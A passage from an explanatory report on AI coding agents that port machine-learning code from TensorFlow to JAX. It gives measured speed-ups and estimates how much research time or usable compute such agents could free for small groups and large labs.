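| Smaller | 16 hours | 2 hours | 8 times |
| Larger | 32 hours | 5 hours | 6.4 times |

On small public models, the experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because reading the agents' code took up much of the time saved. In a separate test on the two largest models, the agents completed about 60% of a checklist of required features. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) describes the same project as cutting months of work to a few weeks, a much larger saving in hours than in the two measured cases. The project moved code from TensorFlow to JAX, which suits TPUs better, but did not change the chip. Even a correctly translated program can run badly on a new chip.

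A saving of this size would matter a lot to a group with a 30-day grant. If porting the code by hand takes three weeks, the group has nine days left for research. With no extra chips from Google, agents that make the porting 1.7 times as fast would leave almost 18 days, about twice as much time. Agents that make it 6.4 times as fast would leave nearly 27 days, about three times as much.

Large labs would instead gain compute from agents that make idle accelerators usable. In the CES formula, these agents increase K, the compute available for research, so part of the research effort turns into compute. This could help a lab that can't buy enough Nvidia chips but can rent TPUs or Trainium. But the gain is limited, because if a third of a lab's accelerators were idle for lack of software, getting them all to work would give it a one-time 50% increase in usable compute.
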